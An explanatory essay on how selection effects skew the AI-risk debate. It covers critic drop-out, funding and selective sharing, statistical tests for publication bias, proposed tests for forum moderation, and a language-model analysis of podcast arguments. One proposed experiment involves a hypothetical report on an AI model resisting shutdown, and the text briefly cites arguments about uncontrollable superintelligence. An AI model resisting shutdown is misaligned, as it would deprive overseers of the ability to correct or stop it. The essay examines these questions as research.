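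Weak criticism can look like evidence that the critics are wrong. A LessWrong user called Raemon at first held back from accepting the arguments for AI risk, because they were complicated and a clever arguer might have made a false claim convincing. Over about four years, published replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, helped change Raemon's mind because the critics didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon later found critics who addressed most of the important points, and thought that some of their arguments changed which actions looked best but none showed that the risk was small.

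Noosphere89 agreed that weak replies are evidence for the claim, but argued that strong selection limits how much anyone can learn from them. The strength of this evidence depends on who wrote the replies. Suppose critics who left early write weak replies 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it is not. A weak reply from one of them has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If critics who have studied the question for years write weak replies 70% of the time when the danger is real and 20% when it is not, the ratio is 3.5. An outsider should therefore find out how far a critic got in studying the question before counting a weak reply in favour of the worried side.

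### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, accepted that the selection Sempere described had occurred but thought it was a minor factor. Every widespread claim undergoes some irrelevant selection, he wrote. For example, people probably state twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When a debate has lasted for decades and both sides have advocates, selection usually means a reader has to spend a few more minutes looking for the other side's arguments.

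He also argued that people on both sides have already searched long enough for even a tenfold difference in effort to matter much less than it did early on. Whether that is true depends on how thoroughly people have searched the neglected side. Suppose each year of work on a side finds a tenth of that side's undiscovered arguments. After ten years of work on danger and one on reassurance, people have found 65% of the danger arguments and 10% of the reassuring ones. After 100 years and ten years, the figures are nearly 100% and 65%. The difference almost disappears only after about 500 years and 50 years, when people have found over 99% of the arguments on each side.

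Nobody knows which of these is closest to the real debate. New AI systems also keep adding to the pool of arguments, because each one can reveal a false assumption in an old argument or prompt a new one. Sempere similarly complained that much of the early case for danger assumed AI designs quite unlike modern ones, and he was unsure which of its concerns still applied.

Bensinger's other main reply was that the wider culture pushes people the other way. AI killing everyone sounds weird, and he thought people need time and sympathetic company before they can take the possibility seriously. Academics have an incentive to ignore a subject that is hard to publish on, and machine learning researchers have financial and social reasons to deny that their work is dangerous. Machine learning is a much larger field than AI safety and contains the experts most people would trust, so he guessed that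 selection in intellectual circles as a whole probably favoured arguments against the danger. He thought the incentive within effective altruism in 2023 was to give a middling probability, so as to seem both concerned and moderate.

These pressures may well explain why many people never become worried, but the writing of those who do is still subject to selection. Ridicule from outside can even strengthen that selection. If joining a debate means losing colleagues' respect, those who join will on average be more strongly convinced than if it didn't. Their willingness to accept that loss is some evidence that they found the arguments good, but we would also expect it in the table's example if the first round drove most people away. And if outsiders ignore the subject, the wider culture can contain many doubters and still produce few developed objections.

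Sempere pointed out that nobody held a job like Bensinger's at a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". This suggests that people have put more effort into finding arguments for AI risk than arguments against it. The imbalance would matter less if AI companies paid their own staff to examine the case for danger in detail and published what they found.

### Departing members, favoured researchers and chosen results

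Drop-out can also continue after people join. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, discussed why cults often become more convinced after a prophecy fails. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, survived the passing of 1975, when they had expected Armageddon. The usual explanation is that people who have given up a great deal for a belief can't bear to admit they were wrong. Yudkowsky proposed that the least committed members also leave, so the average commitment of the rest rises and nobody remains to restrain the most extreme. He compared this to a liquid cooling as its fastest molecules escape.

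A group's average confidence in its doctrine can rise after a failed prediction even if every member responds in the right direction, by becoming less confident. Suppose half the members are 90% confident and half are 60% confident, for an average of 75%. A prediction fails, and everyone becomes ten points less confident. If those now at 50% leave, the average among those who remain is 80%. Similarly, if staff who become alarmed resign from an AI company, an internal survey could show growing calm even as every employee becomes more worried. An outsider who wants to know how a community responded to an event should follow the same people over time, including those who left.

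Funders can produce a similar effect by choosing among researchers. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting anyone in it. The bias requires only that researchers use different methods and that the community rewards merit. A company funds scientists whose honestly chosen methods tend to give results it likes. The money lets them do more research, so they publish more and gain influence, and younger scientists copy the methods that seem to succeed. Holman and Bruner also doubted that independent funding would solve the problem, because a funder that rewards a strong publication record may end up favouring the scientists whom industry money made productive.

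This mechanism works the same way whichever conclusion the funder prefers. Suppose ten researchers use a method that points to danger in 60% of studies, and ten others use a method that does so in 30%. If each researcher completes ten studies, 45% of the results will point to danger. If a worried donor pays the first ten to complete three times as many studies, the share rises to 53%, and it rises further once students start choosing the better-funded method. An AI company that funded the other ten would lower the share in the same way. Checking each researcher's integrity would reveal nothing wrong in either case, so an outsider needs to ask why researchers using one method got more money than those using the other.

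*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the selective sharing of research results. The model is based on the tobacco industry, which publicised genuine independent studies that happened to suit it. Scientists in the model test whether one action is better than another and share everything they find. A propagandist passes on to policymakers only the results that point the wrong way by chance. The policymakers update correctly on all the evidence they see, but they can still become confident in the wrong answer while the scientists converge on the right one.

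Small studies make the propagandist's work easier. If a treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the question is whether it does better than 50%, a study of ten patients will show fewer than five successes about 17% of the time, while a study of 100 patients will show fewer than 50 only about 2% of the time. A thousand patients split into 100 small studies will produce about 17 misleading results, but split into ten large studies they will usually produce none. The AI debate contains many short essays and small experiments, so anyone on either side who wants to make a one-sided collection has plenty of honest material to choose from.

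### Removing support and showing error

An insider who learns about drop-out may wonder whether they hold their belief only because they were the kind of person who kept reading. Philosophers have studied this worry as the problem of irrelevant influences. In a well-known example, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that people who had studied there mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, even though where someone studied has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound.

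Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, doubted that learning why one holds a belief undermines the belief as much as it seems to. He argued that much of the force of such a discovery comes from the disagreement it brings to mind. Cohen already knew that capable philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, and learning why he had ended up on one side added little to that. If White's argument carries over to AI risk, a worried researcher should be troubled mainly by the capable people who heard the same arguments and rejected them. But drop-out hides some of those people, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is.

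Katia Vavova argued in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that evidence of such an influence is sometimes, but not always, evidence of error. On her account, people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the reasoning in question, so a worried researcher can't dismiss the concern by citing the strength of the arguments for danger. But Vavova didn't require people to prove independently that they are reliable before believing anything. Nobody could meet that requirement, since any such proof would have to use some of the abilities under suspicion.

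Whether the drop-out model gives insiders a good independent reason to think they are mistaken depends on how often groups like theirs turn out to be wrong. Religions are one possible comparison, and most of them must be at least partly wrong because they contradict one another. Another is scientific theories that began as minority views, some of which were right, though many others failed and are now forgotten. The Samotsvety forecaster accepted that the argument from selection would also have applied to early theories that scientists later vindicated. People who agree about how drop-out works can therefore still disagree about how much it should lower an insider's confidence, depending on which groups they think the worried community resembles.

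Outsiders face a simpler task, because they can separate whether a discovery about selection removes support for a claim or shows that the claim is false. Someone who reads three o'clock on a clock and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday has lost their reason for thinking it is three, without gaining a reason to think it isn't. Philosophers call the news about the clock an undercutting defeater, and they would call a working clock that shows five a rebutting defeater.

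Drop-out is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose an outsider put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then raised it to 20% on learning that nearly everyone who had studied the arguments in depth was convinced. If drop-out would have produced that near-unanimity whether or not the danger is real, the outsider should return to about 5%. If near-unanimity is still twice as likely when the danger is real, the outsider should settle on about 10%. In neither case should the estimate fall below 5%, because the model contains no evidence that AI is safe. Similarly, a software engineer who felt reassured because nobody at their company worries about AI should move back up toward their earlier estimate of the risk if they learn that the worried employees resigned.

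## How statisticians detect missing and suppressed studies

Statisticians have spent decades on a version of this problem in which the evidence is numerical. A typical study reports an estimated effect, such as how much a drug reduces deaths, and a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted the estimate. The z-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of getting a z-statistic at least that far from zero if the true effect is zero. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

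Publication bias usually favours statistically significant results, so the missing studies tend to be the ones that found little. This distorts meta-analyses, which combine many studies of a question into a single estimate.

### Reweighting when the pass rates are known

Suppose researchers complete 205 studies and only 5 have positive results. Journals publish all 5, along with 20 of the other 200. Readers see 25 studies, of which 20% are positive.

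A reader who knows the pass rates can correct for the selection by weighting each published study by the inverse of its pass rate. Each positive study counts once, and each of the 20 published negative studies counts ten times, for itself and nine unpublished ones. The weighted total is 5 + 200 = 205, so the positive share is 5 ÷ 205, or 2.4%.

The reader needs to know only the ratio between the two publication rates. If journals had published 40% of the positive studies and 4% of the rest, readers would have seen 2 positive studies and 8 negative ones, and the same tenfold weighting would give 2.4%. But an error in the ratio distorts the answer, so a reader who thought it was five to one would get 4.8%, double the true share. If journals had published no negative studies, the method would fail because the reader would have none to weight.

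*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) tested how well this kind of weighting predicts the result of a repeated study, using simulated literatures. Even under strong selection, the corrected forecasts were too high less than 55% of the time, compared with about half the time for an unbiased forecast. In real literatures nobody reports the pass rates, so statisticians look for traces of selection in the published results.

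### Small studies with large effects

Small studies have larger standard errors, so they need larger estimates to reach significance. With a standard error of 0.1, an estimate of 0.2 is enough, but with a standard error of 0.5, the estimate has to be about 1. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will show larger effects than the big ones.

A funnel plot can reveal missing studies. The analyst plots each study's effect against its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. If nothing is missing and all the studies estimate the same effect, the small studies scatter widely but evenly at the bottom, and the plot looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with unimpressive results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

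Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned the picture into a regression:

z = a + b × (1 ÷ standard error)

If every study estimates the same effect b without bias, each study's z-statistic is b divided by its standard error, plus noise that averages zero. The line relating z-statistics to 1/standard error then has an intercept, a, of zero. If studies exaggerate the effect in proportion to their standard errors, a moves away from zero.

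To check the method, Egger and colleagues compared eight meta-analyses with large trials of the same treatments. Four agreed with the large trial and four had found bigger benefits. The regression showed asymmetry in three of the four that disagreed and in none of the four that agreed. They then found asymmetry in 38% of 37 meta-analyses from leading medical journals and 13% of 38 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

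A funnel plot can also be asymmetric when no study is missing. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses of randomised controlled trials* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) lists several causes. Early, small trials may enrol high-risk patients, who benefit more. Large trials may deliver a treatment less thoroughly. Small trials often have weaker methods, which tend to inflate effects. For some measures, such as the odds ratio, the standard error depends mathematically on the size of the effect, which makes the plot asymmetric. Asymmetry can also arise by chance.

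Trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack show why a lopsided funnel plot is hard to interpret. Small trials found that magnesium saved lives, but a very large trial called ISIS-4 found no benefit, and the funnel plot is clearly lopsided. Many of the favourable small trials had results that weren't statistically significant, so a preference for publishing significant results can't fully explain the pattern. Sterne and colleagues thought it plausible that the small trials had flawed methods, or that standard care had improved by the time of ISIS-4. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) likewise argued in a letter that one of the original paper's asymmetric plots probably reflected real differences between the trials.

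The funnel can also be symmetrical despite heavy suppression if journals publish striking results in both directions and ignore the dull ones in between. The regression is also weak when there are few studies. Sterne and colleagues advised against using it with fewer than ten studies, or when all the studies are about the same size, and concluded that only a minority of meta-analyses are suitable for it.

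### Results just past the threshold

Other tests use the distribution of published results around the significance threshold instead of study size. Without selection, a z-statistic of 1.95 should be about as common as one of 1.97. The caliper test counts the results in a narrow band on each side of the 1.96 threshold and checks whether chance could explain the difference. If 60 results fall just above the threshold and 30 just below, chance alone would put 60 or more of the 90 above it only about 0.1% of the time.

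A jump in the number of results just past the threshold for statistical significance is hard to explain innocently, even if the studies differ in every other way. It can mean that journals rejected results that just missed the threshold, or that researchers p-hacked, trying different analyses until one gave a significant result.

A narrow band contains few results, but a wide one may contain more on one side simply because of the overall shape of the distribution. The test also can't detect selection away from the threshold. For example, a journal that accepted only very strong results might leave no jump at 1.96. Authors also round their numbers, which can create false bumps.

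The p-curve is the distribution of p-values among statistically significant results (those below 0.05). If the true effect is zero, these p-values are spread evenly, so 20% should be below 0.01 and 20% should be between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is a real effect, smaller p-values are more common. For studies with a 50% chance of reaching significance, the shares are about 54% and 7%. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) worked out conditions under which a p-curve without p-hacking can never rise towards 0.05, so a cluster of p-values just under 0.05 suggests p-hacking.

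The p-curve addresses a different question from the other tests, namely whether a set of significant results contains any real effect. Because it leaves out insignificant results, it can't directly show how many are missing. In the 205-study example, it would use the 5 positive studies and ignore the other 20, regardless of what journals had done with the remaining 180.

Both methods also depend on results being near the threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) tried caliper widths from 0.05 to 0.50 and found little consistent sign of bunching. The p-curve was useless for this literature because some studies used data from millions of users of commercial learning platforms. With samples that large, almost any effect is highly significant, so researchers don't need to manipulate results to reach significance.

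### Estimating the pass rates

Selection models, which Larry Hedges and other statisticians developed from the 1980s onwards, try to estimate the pass rates themselves. They start from a simple relationship:

share of published results at z = share of the pool at z × pass rate at z ÷ average pass rate

The simplest version assumes one pass rate for all significant results and another for all insignificant ones. Statisticians then find the combination of average effect, variation in effects and relative pass rate that best fits the published record. They can use that relative pass rate to reweight the studies, as in the 205-study example.

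Both the pool of completed studies and the rate at which they get published are unknown. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017; final version 2019) showed how extra information can separate the two.

One way to detect suppressed studies is systematic replication, in which other researchers repeat a set of published studies and report every outcome. Without selection, an original study and a repeat of the same size are equally likely to be significant, so pairs in which only the original is significant should be as common as pairs in which only the repeat is. If there are 50 pairs of the first kind and 5 of the second, insignificant original studies must have been a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones.

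The other source is variation in study size, which also underlies the funnel plot. If large and small studies have similar true effects, small studies' results should look like large studies' results with more noise added, and any other difference is due to selection. This approach needs no replications, but it fails if researchers run small studies where they expect large effects.

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had repeated. Insignificant results were an estimated 2.9% as likely as significant ones to enter this sample by the replication method, and 3.8% as likely by the study-size method. After correction for this selection, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before. The estimates partly reflect the replication team's choices, because the team had picked the most important significant finding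 from each paper.

Selection varied in direction and strength between research topics. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies that found no significant effect. In research on whether deworming makes children heavier, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, but the data were too noisy to establish that any selection had occurred.

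### Why the tests disagree when true effects vary

These methods work best when all the studies measure roughly the same thing. Many literatures mix different treatments, populations and outcomes, and this variation can hide signs of selection or create false ones.

Suppose a field publishes all its studies, half of which test useless treatments and half very effective ones. Their z-statistics will form one cluster around zero and another at high values. Under a selection model that assumes a single bell-shaped spread of true effects, the dip between the clusters may look like missing studies. A caliper test will detect no problem, because there is no sudden jump. The result of Egger's regression will depend on whether researchers happened to test the effective treatments in small studies. The three methods can therefore disagree about whether studies are missing.

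Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, gave an example in which a selection model got the direction of the bias wrong. The simulated studies had an average true effect of zero, but a few had large effects. Half of the insignificant results were then removed, with weaker studies more likely to disappear. The model estimated that insignificant results were 1.2 times as likely to appear as significant ones. Its corrected average effect was 0.17, further from zero than the uncorrected 0.13.

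The same paper compared six tests across 5,184 simulated conditions, with between 100 and 1,000 studies in each. Averaged over all conditions, no test reached the usual standard of detecting bias 80% of the time. When the simulation matched its assumptions, the simplest selection model detected bias 77% of the time with 100 studies and 95% with 1,000. But when 40% of the significant results were false positives and the pass rate rose gradually instead of jumping at the threshold, it detected bias only 10% of the time, even with 1,000 studies.

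Schimmack recommended z-curve, which uses the significant results to estimate how many insignificant ones there should have been. In the difficult case just described, it detected bias 27% of the time, which was better than the selection model but still poor. Its main advantage was that its margins of error accurately reflected how much bias could remain, whereas the selection model's contained the true amount only about half the time. Schimmack helped develop z-curve, so the comparison calls for some caution.

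*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) describes that kind of conflict of interest as a general problem. People who invent a statistical method usually design the simulations that test it, and they can easily choose conditions that suit it. The paper proposes a shared set of simulated data on which everyone tests their methods. Its prototype for publication bias used conditions from four earlier studies to test how well various methods detect a real effect after correcting for bias.

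For almost all of the methods, a significant corrected effect had a low likelihood ratio, because they reported one nearly as often when there was no effect as when there was. A finding of no significant effect was more informative. Only RoBMA, which averages over several models of selection, had a higher likelihood ratio for significant effects. Bartoš helped to develop RoBMA, but other researchers had designed the simulated conditions.

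Better tests can't entirely solve the problem. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proved that some kinds of selection can't be detected by any test that uses only the distribution of published z-statistics. Suppose true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each researcher measures an effect twice and reports the larger result. Each published result is then the true effect plus the larger of two random errors. A literature without selection could produce exactly the same distribution if its errors followed that same bell curve and its true effects were distributed like the larger of two such random errors.

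In another of Faridani's examples, an editor publishes each study with a probability equal to the chance, given its result, that the true effect is positive. The published record looks as if every effect is positive and every author is honest, but the true effect is negative in a third of the published studies.

The proof also helps explain why so many tests perform poorly. When true effects vary over a range, a small amount of selection looks almost the same as a slightly different range of effects. As a rough guide, no valid test can reliably detect selection that affects only about one in √n of n results, which is about 1% of 10,000 results or about 10% of 100.

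A test that finds no distortion is therefore weak evidence that a varied literature is complete. A positive result from a test that allows for variation is much stronger evidence of distortion. Faridani designed a new test that can find any detectable trace of distortion given enough data, and applied it to 19,155 statistics from 641 economics articles. It found distortion in all four research designs examined, whereas seven older tests found none after a common correction for rounding. None of the tests found distortion in a database of 5,310 large medical trials.

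### Observing the filter directly

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by tracking which studies are planned as well as which are published. With registered reports, for example, a journal reviews the plan for a study before anyone knows the results and decides then whether to publish the study, so the results can't affect the decision.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

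If ordinary studies had the same 44% true success rate as registered reports, and selective publication caused the whole gap between their published success rates, positive results would have been about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones. Andrews and Kasy found a similar ratio with entirely different methods. But part of the gap may come from p-hacking, which turns negative results into positive ones instead of hiding them. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

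Registering a study's plan in advance does not seem to be enough to prevent selective publication. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. After registering a plan, researchers can still decide not to submit a disappointing result, and journals can still reject it.

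Experiments on reviewers isolate the effect of peer review on which studies get published. In 1977, Mahoney sent reviewers versions of the same manuscript that reported different results. According to *Peer review and the publication process*, the evidence suggested reviewers tend to accept papers that confirm established theories and reject those that do not.

Emerson and colleagues later ran a larger experiment, which the European Association of Science Editors summarised in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They wrote two versions of a fake clinical trial that were identical except that one found a difference between treatments and the other did not. Reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, 210 in total, each assessed one version. Those who read the positive version were more likely to recommend it, found fewer errors in it, and gave the identical methods higher marks.

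Science News' *Journal bias* reported that 98% of reviewers at one of the journals recommended publishing the positive version, while 71% recommended the other. Since the two versions were of equal quality, this directly measures R, the ratio of pass rates, at about 1.4 for one step in the process. The marks for methods also show that knowing a paper's conclusion may keep people from judging its quality fairly.

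A ratio of 1.4 is far below 30, which suggests that much of the selection happens before peer review, when researchers decide what to analyse, write up and submit, although the two figures come from different fields. The experiment may also have understated the usual bias, because the journals had warned reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive within the year. *The present and future of peer review* notes that experiments may not reflect real conditions when participants know they are taking part.

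Following real submissions avoids that problem. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* describes a project that examined 472 reports of drug trials submitted to eight medical journals between 2010 and 2012, to see whether negative trials were less likely to be published. The researchers had trouble deciding which trials counted as positive, and they acknowledged in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* that the person who classified the results could see which papers the journals had published. A study like this also misses every trial that was never submitted.

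Researchers enter each trial in a public register before it has results, so the register can list trials that are never published. In 1997, Egger and colleagues thought registers were unlikely to become widespread in the foreseeable future, but by 2011 Sterne and colleagues recommended searching them for unpublished trials. A meta-analysis of only registered trials should be free of publication bias if every registered trial reports the outcome of interest.

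### What each method requires

| Method | Needed for each study | Needed about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot and Egger's regression | Effect and standard error | Reason to think large and small studies have similar true effects |
| Caliper test | z-statistic or exact p-value | The threshold that authors or journals care about |
| P-curve | Exact p-value, if significant | The threshold for significance |
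| Selection model | Effect and standard error | A plausible form for the pass rates |
| Reweighting | A label, such as positive or negative | The relative pass rates |
| Register or submission records | A label, and whether it appeared | A full list of what entered |
| Registered-report comparison | A label | A group accepted before anyone knew the results |
| Experiment on reviewers | Two versions that differ only in the result | The reviewers' decisions |

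The first four methods need a numerical effect and its standard error, or a statistic calculated from them, so in their usual form they can't be used on written arguments. The others need only a way to sort items by their conclusions and either a record of what entered the filter or control over what enters it.

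## Applying those tests to written arguments about AI risk

Written arguments have no standard errors, so the nearest substitute for a funnel plot would use quality in place of precision. Judges would grade each argument, and an analyst would check whether the balance between the two sides changes as the grades fall. If the best arguments were evenly split but nine in ten of the worst pointed to danger, weak reassuring arguments might be missing. They might also have been made elsewhere, since a person who finds the subject silly can say so on social media without writing a forum post.

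Copying is a second obstacle. The studies in a meta-analysis usually cover different patients, but fifty posts about AI may all restate an argument from the same book. The analyst would have to group the copies before applying the tests, and people disagree about when two arguments are the same.

To use a selection model, an analyst must assume how results were distributed before filtering. Nobody has a plausible formula for the distribution of arguments, so the analyst would need to see the rejected pieces as well as the published ones. But an analyst who has both can compare them directly and doesn't need the model.

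Experiments on AI systems do produce numbers, so the ordinary tests can apply to them. But these experiments often use different models and tasks, and the tests work poorly when true effects vary. Researchers also have many ways to reach a preferred result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choice of model, the wording of prompts, the sampling settings and the decision about what to report, and recommends registering plans in advance.

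*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, which leaves policymakers with a poor view of what AI can't do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% reported that machine learning beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. Unpublished negative results could distort the risk debate in either direction, because they could include both reassuring results, such as a search that found no dangerous behaviour, and alarming ones, such as a safety method that didn't work.

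### Four proposed tests

Each of the four designs below either compares what enters a filter with what leaves it or controls what enters. They are proposals, and their numbers are invented.

**Blind grading.** LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first submission. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they publish those they reject, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check their decisions. A researcher could collect accepted and rejected submissions about AI risk, remove the authors' names and the moderators' decisions, and ask judges to grade them. The judges would still see which side each piece supports, so the panel should include equal numbers of people worried about AI risk and sceptics.

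The researcher would then compare acceptance rates among pieces with the same grade. If moderators select only for quality, they might accept 20% of middling pieces from each side. If they favour pieces that warn of danger, they might accept 20% of the middling ones but only 10% of the middling reassuring ones. R, the ratio of pass rates at equal quality, would then be 2. The researcher would need about 200 pieces from each side at that grade to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

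A rule can favour one side even if moderators apply it fairly. *lw team is adjusting moderation policy* includes a draft explanation for rejected authors, which gives failing to build on the site's well-known "standard responses and objections" as a reason for rejection. This rule saves readers from repetition. But if most of the standard responses are replies to reassuring arguments, a newcomer who thinks AI is safe has more to answer than one who agrees with the site. To detect this, judges could grade each piece twice, with and without credit for engaging with earlier posts. If R is 1 with the credit and 2 without it, the rule explains the gap.

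In *lw moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), a moderator described moderation as setting a bar, where raising it keeps out more bad posts but also more good ones. Raising the bar also magnifies a small bias. Suppose moderators' ratings of equally good pieces follow a normal distribution, but reassuring pieces are rated half a standard deviation too low. If the bar is at the average rating for danger pieces, 50% of those pass and 31% of the reassuring ones do, so R is 1.6. If moderators raise the bar by two standard deviations, the pass rates fall to 2.3% and 0.6%, and R rises to 3.7.

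This design covers only newcomers who submitted something, so it can't measure how many people with reassuring arguments expected rejection and never submitted.

Emerson and colleagues gave reviewers two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in the result. Researchers could do the same with a report on whether an AI model tries to avoid being shut down. The model would try in 36 of 40 trials in one version and in 4 of 40 in the other. Both versions would contain the same five deliberate mistakes in method, and each reader would get one version at random. The two groups should find about the same number of mistakes if readers judge only quality, but the group with the reassuring version should find more if readers favour the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

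Counting mistakes is better than asking readers how convincing the report is. Someone with good evidence that models resist shutdown is right to be less convinced by a report that concludes they don't. That person may also, understandably, look harder for mistakes in it, but if most readers on a forum do this, equally good reports will fare differently there.

Outsiders can apply these tests informally to published arguments. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argued that many AI researchers and companies have an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers and profits depend on unobstructed development. The same argument applies to safety researchers, whose funding depends on people believing in the danger. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, dismissed that possibility in a footnote, saying that if safety researchers lost their jobs because safety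 had turned out to be easy, humanity would be better off than if nobody had considered the problem. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether a salary affects a researcher's judgment. Both conflicts should be tested the same way, though the AI companies' conflict may deserve more weight because they have far more money at stake.

In one possible test, a panel of sceptics and people worried about AI risk would publish a list of 100 unanswered questions, such as whether a certain training method makes models easier to correct. The organisers would draw 40 at random, assign them randomly to writers, and publish every competent answer, whatever it concluded. They would then compare these answers with ordinary writing on the same questions.

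Suppose 80% of the ordinary writing points to danger. If about 80% of the registered answers do too, selective searching and publishing probably didn't cause the skew. If only 50% do, selection probably caused much of it. With 40 questions, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the register could detect a large effect but not a small one. It also couldn't separate the effect of selective searching from that of selective publishing. The panel would need to agree on the questions, because a list of ways AI could fail would produce alarming answers even from fair-minded writers.

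The caliper test looks for an unexplained jump in results around the level that journals reward. Forums have similar thresholds. LessWrong, for instance, can collapse comments with negative scores, so that readers have to click to see them. If voters care only about quality, the ratio of comments warning about AI to comments reassuring readers should be about the same just above the cut-off as just below it. If some voters want to hide reassuring comments, a disproportionate share of those comments should fall just below it. For example, among comments within a point of the cut-off, 50% of the warnings but 65% of the reassuring comments might be hidden.

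A pile-up is not enough evidence by itself, because fewer people see a collapsed comment, so it collects fewer later votes and its score tends to stay where it is. This should affect both sides equally, so the test has to compare them. The same idea works for LessWrong's yearly review. If judges found that reassuring posts that narrowly missed selection were better than danger posts that narrowly made it, reassuring posts would have been held to a higher standard. This is probably the easiest of the four tests to run where vote totals are public.

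### What language models extracted from podcast interviews

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares arguments about AI on a large scale, though it studies disagreement rather than selection. It analyses the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two to three hours. The September 2026 version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, independently summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and a third, from OpenAI, combined their summaries. The models then split each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgments. They also added premises that the speaker seemed to assume without stating, and labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

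Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects found in the podcast, 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral, or about 1.2 pessimistic conclusions for each optimistic one. The podcast was therefore much more balanced than LessWrong, but these figures can't explain why. LessWrong may be better at discarding bad reassuring arguments, or worse at passing on good ones.

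Across all topics, including jobs and misinformation, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic conclusions and 5.33 for neutral ones. Adjusting for topic, date, and the speaker's profession and gender narrowed the gap between pessimists and optimists from 0.38 premises to about 0.31. Koçak and colleagues suggested that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. Because the averages cover more than existential risk, they can't show that the case for AI catastrophe is better developed than the case against it.

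The number of premises is also a poor guide to an argument's quality. In one pair of arguments that the paper examines closely, the optimist, AI researcher Yann LeCun, had 15 premises and the pessimist, Yampolskiy, had eight. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of a superintelligent AI is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. The models recorded this as a single nested argument, so it could fail if one important premise is false. They recorded three parallel routes to LeCun's conclusion that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Parallel routes normally make an argument more robust, because its conclusion can still hold if one of them fails. But LeCun's premises deal with different dangers (rogue AI, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion), and showing that bioweapons are hard to build does nothing to rule out rogue AI.

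Models in the study compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and rated the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. They were then used to identify root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40% of these were about causes, 26% were forecasts, and 11% were about values. Current facts accounted for 19%, although they made up 39% of the premises. If this is right, the two sides mostly disagree about claims that are hard to check today. One-sided selection can do the most harm to such claims because readers have little else to correct it with.

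### Selection by the host, and bias in the models

Fridman's choice of guests affects all these figures. Speakers from industry were less likely than academics to be pessimistic, and the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after the release of ChatGPT. A host who invited more people from industry, or who recorded more episodes before ChatGPT, would have got a different balance of optimism and pessimism. Guests also decide whether to accept, and a capable researcher who thinks AI risk is not worth discussing may never be asked about it. The 209 conclusions come from far fewer people, because some guests appear more than once and a single guest can supply many conclusions.

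Fridman's questions can also affect the number of premises. If he asked pessimists to explain themselves more often, they would have given more reasons. The models left out his side of the conversation, so readers can't tell from their output which premises were replies to a challenge. One advantage of the podcast is that readers' votes don't decide which parts of an interview get published. Most of the selection probably happens through the invitations and the questions.

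The models may have added biases of their own. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) notes that systems for summarising research can leave out negative findings and make mixed evidence look more consistent than it is. The summaries here may similarly have turned hedged remarks into clear optimism or pessimism, which would help explain why only 16 of the 209 conclusions were neutral.

The models' training might also have covered one side's arguments better, leading them to fill in more of that side's missing steps. This matters because the arguments for 76% of all conclusions contained at least one premise the speaker had not stated. But the share of unstated premises was almost the same for optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so this bias probably doesn't explain the difference in length.

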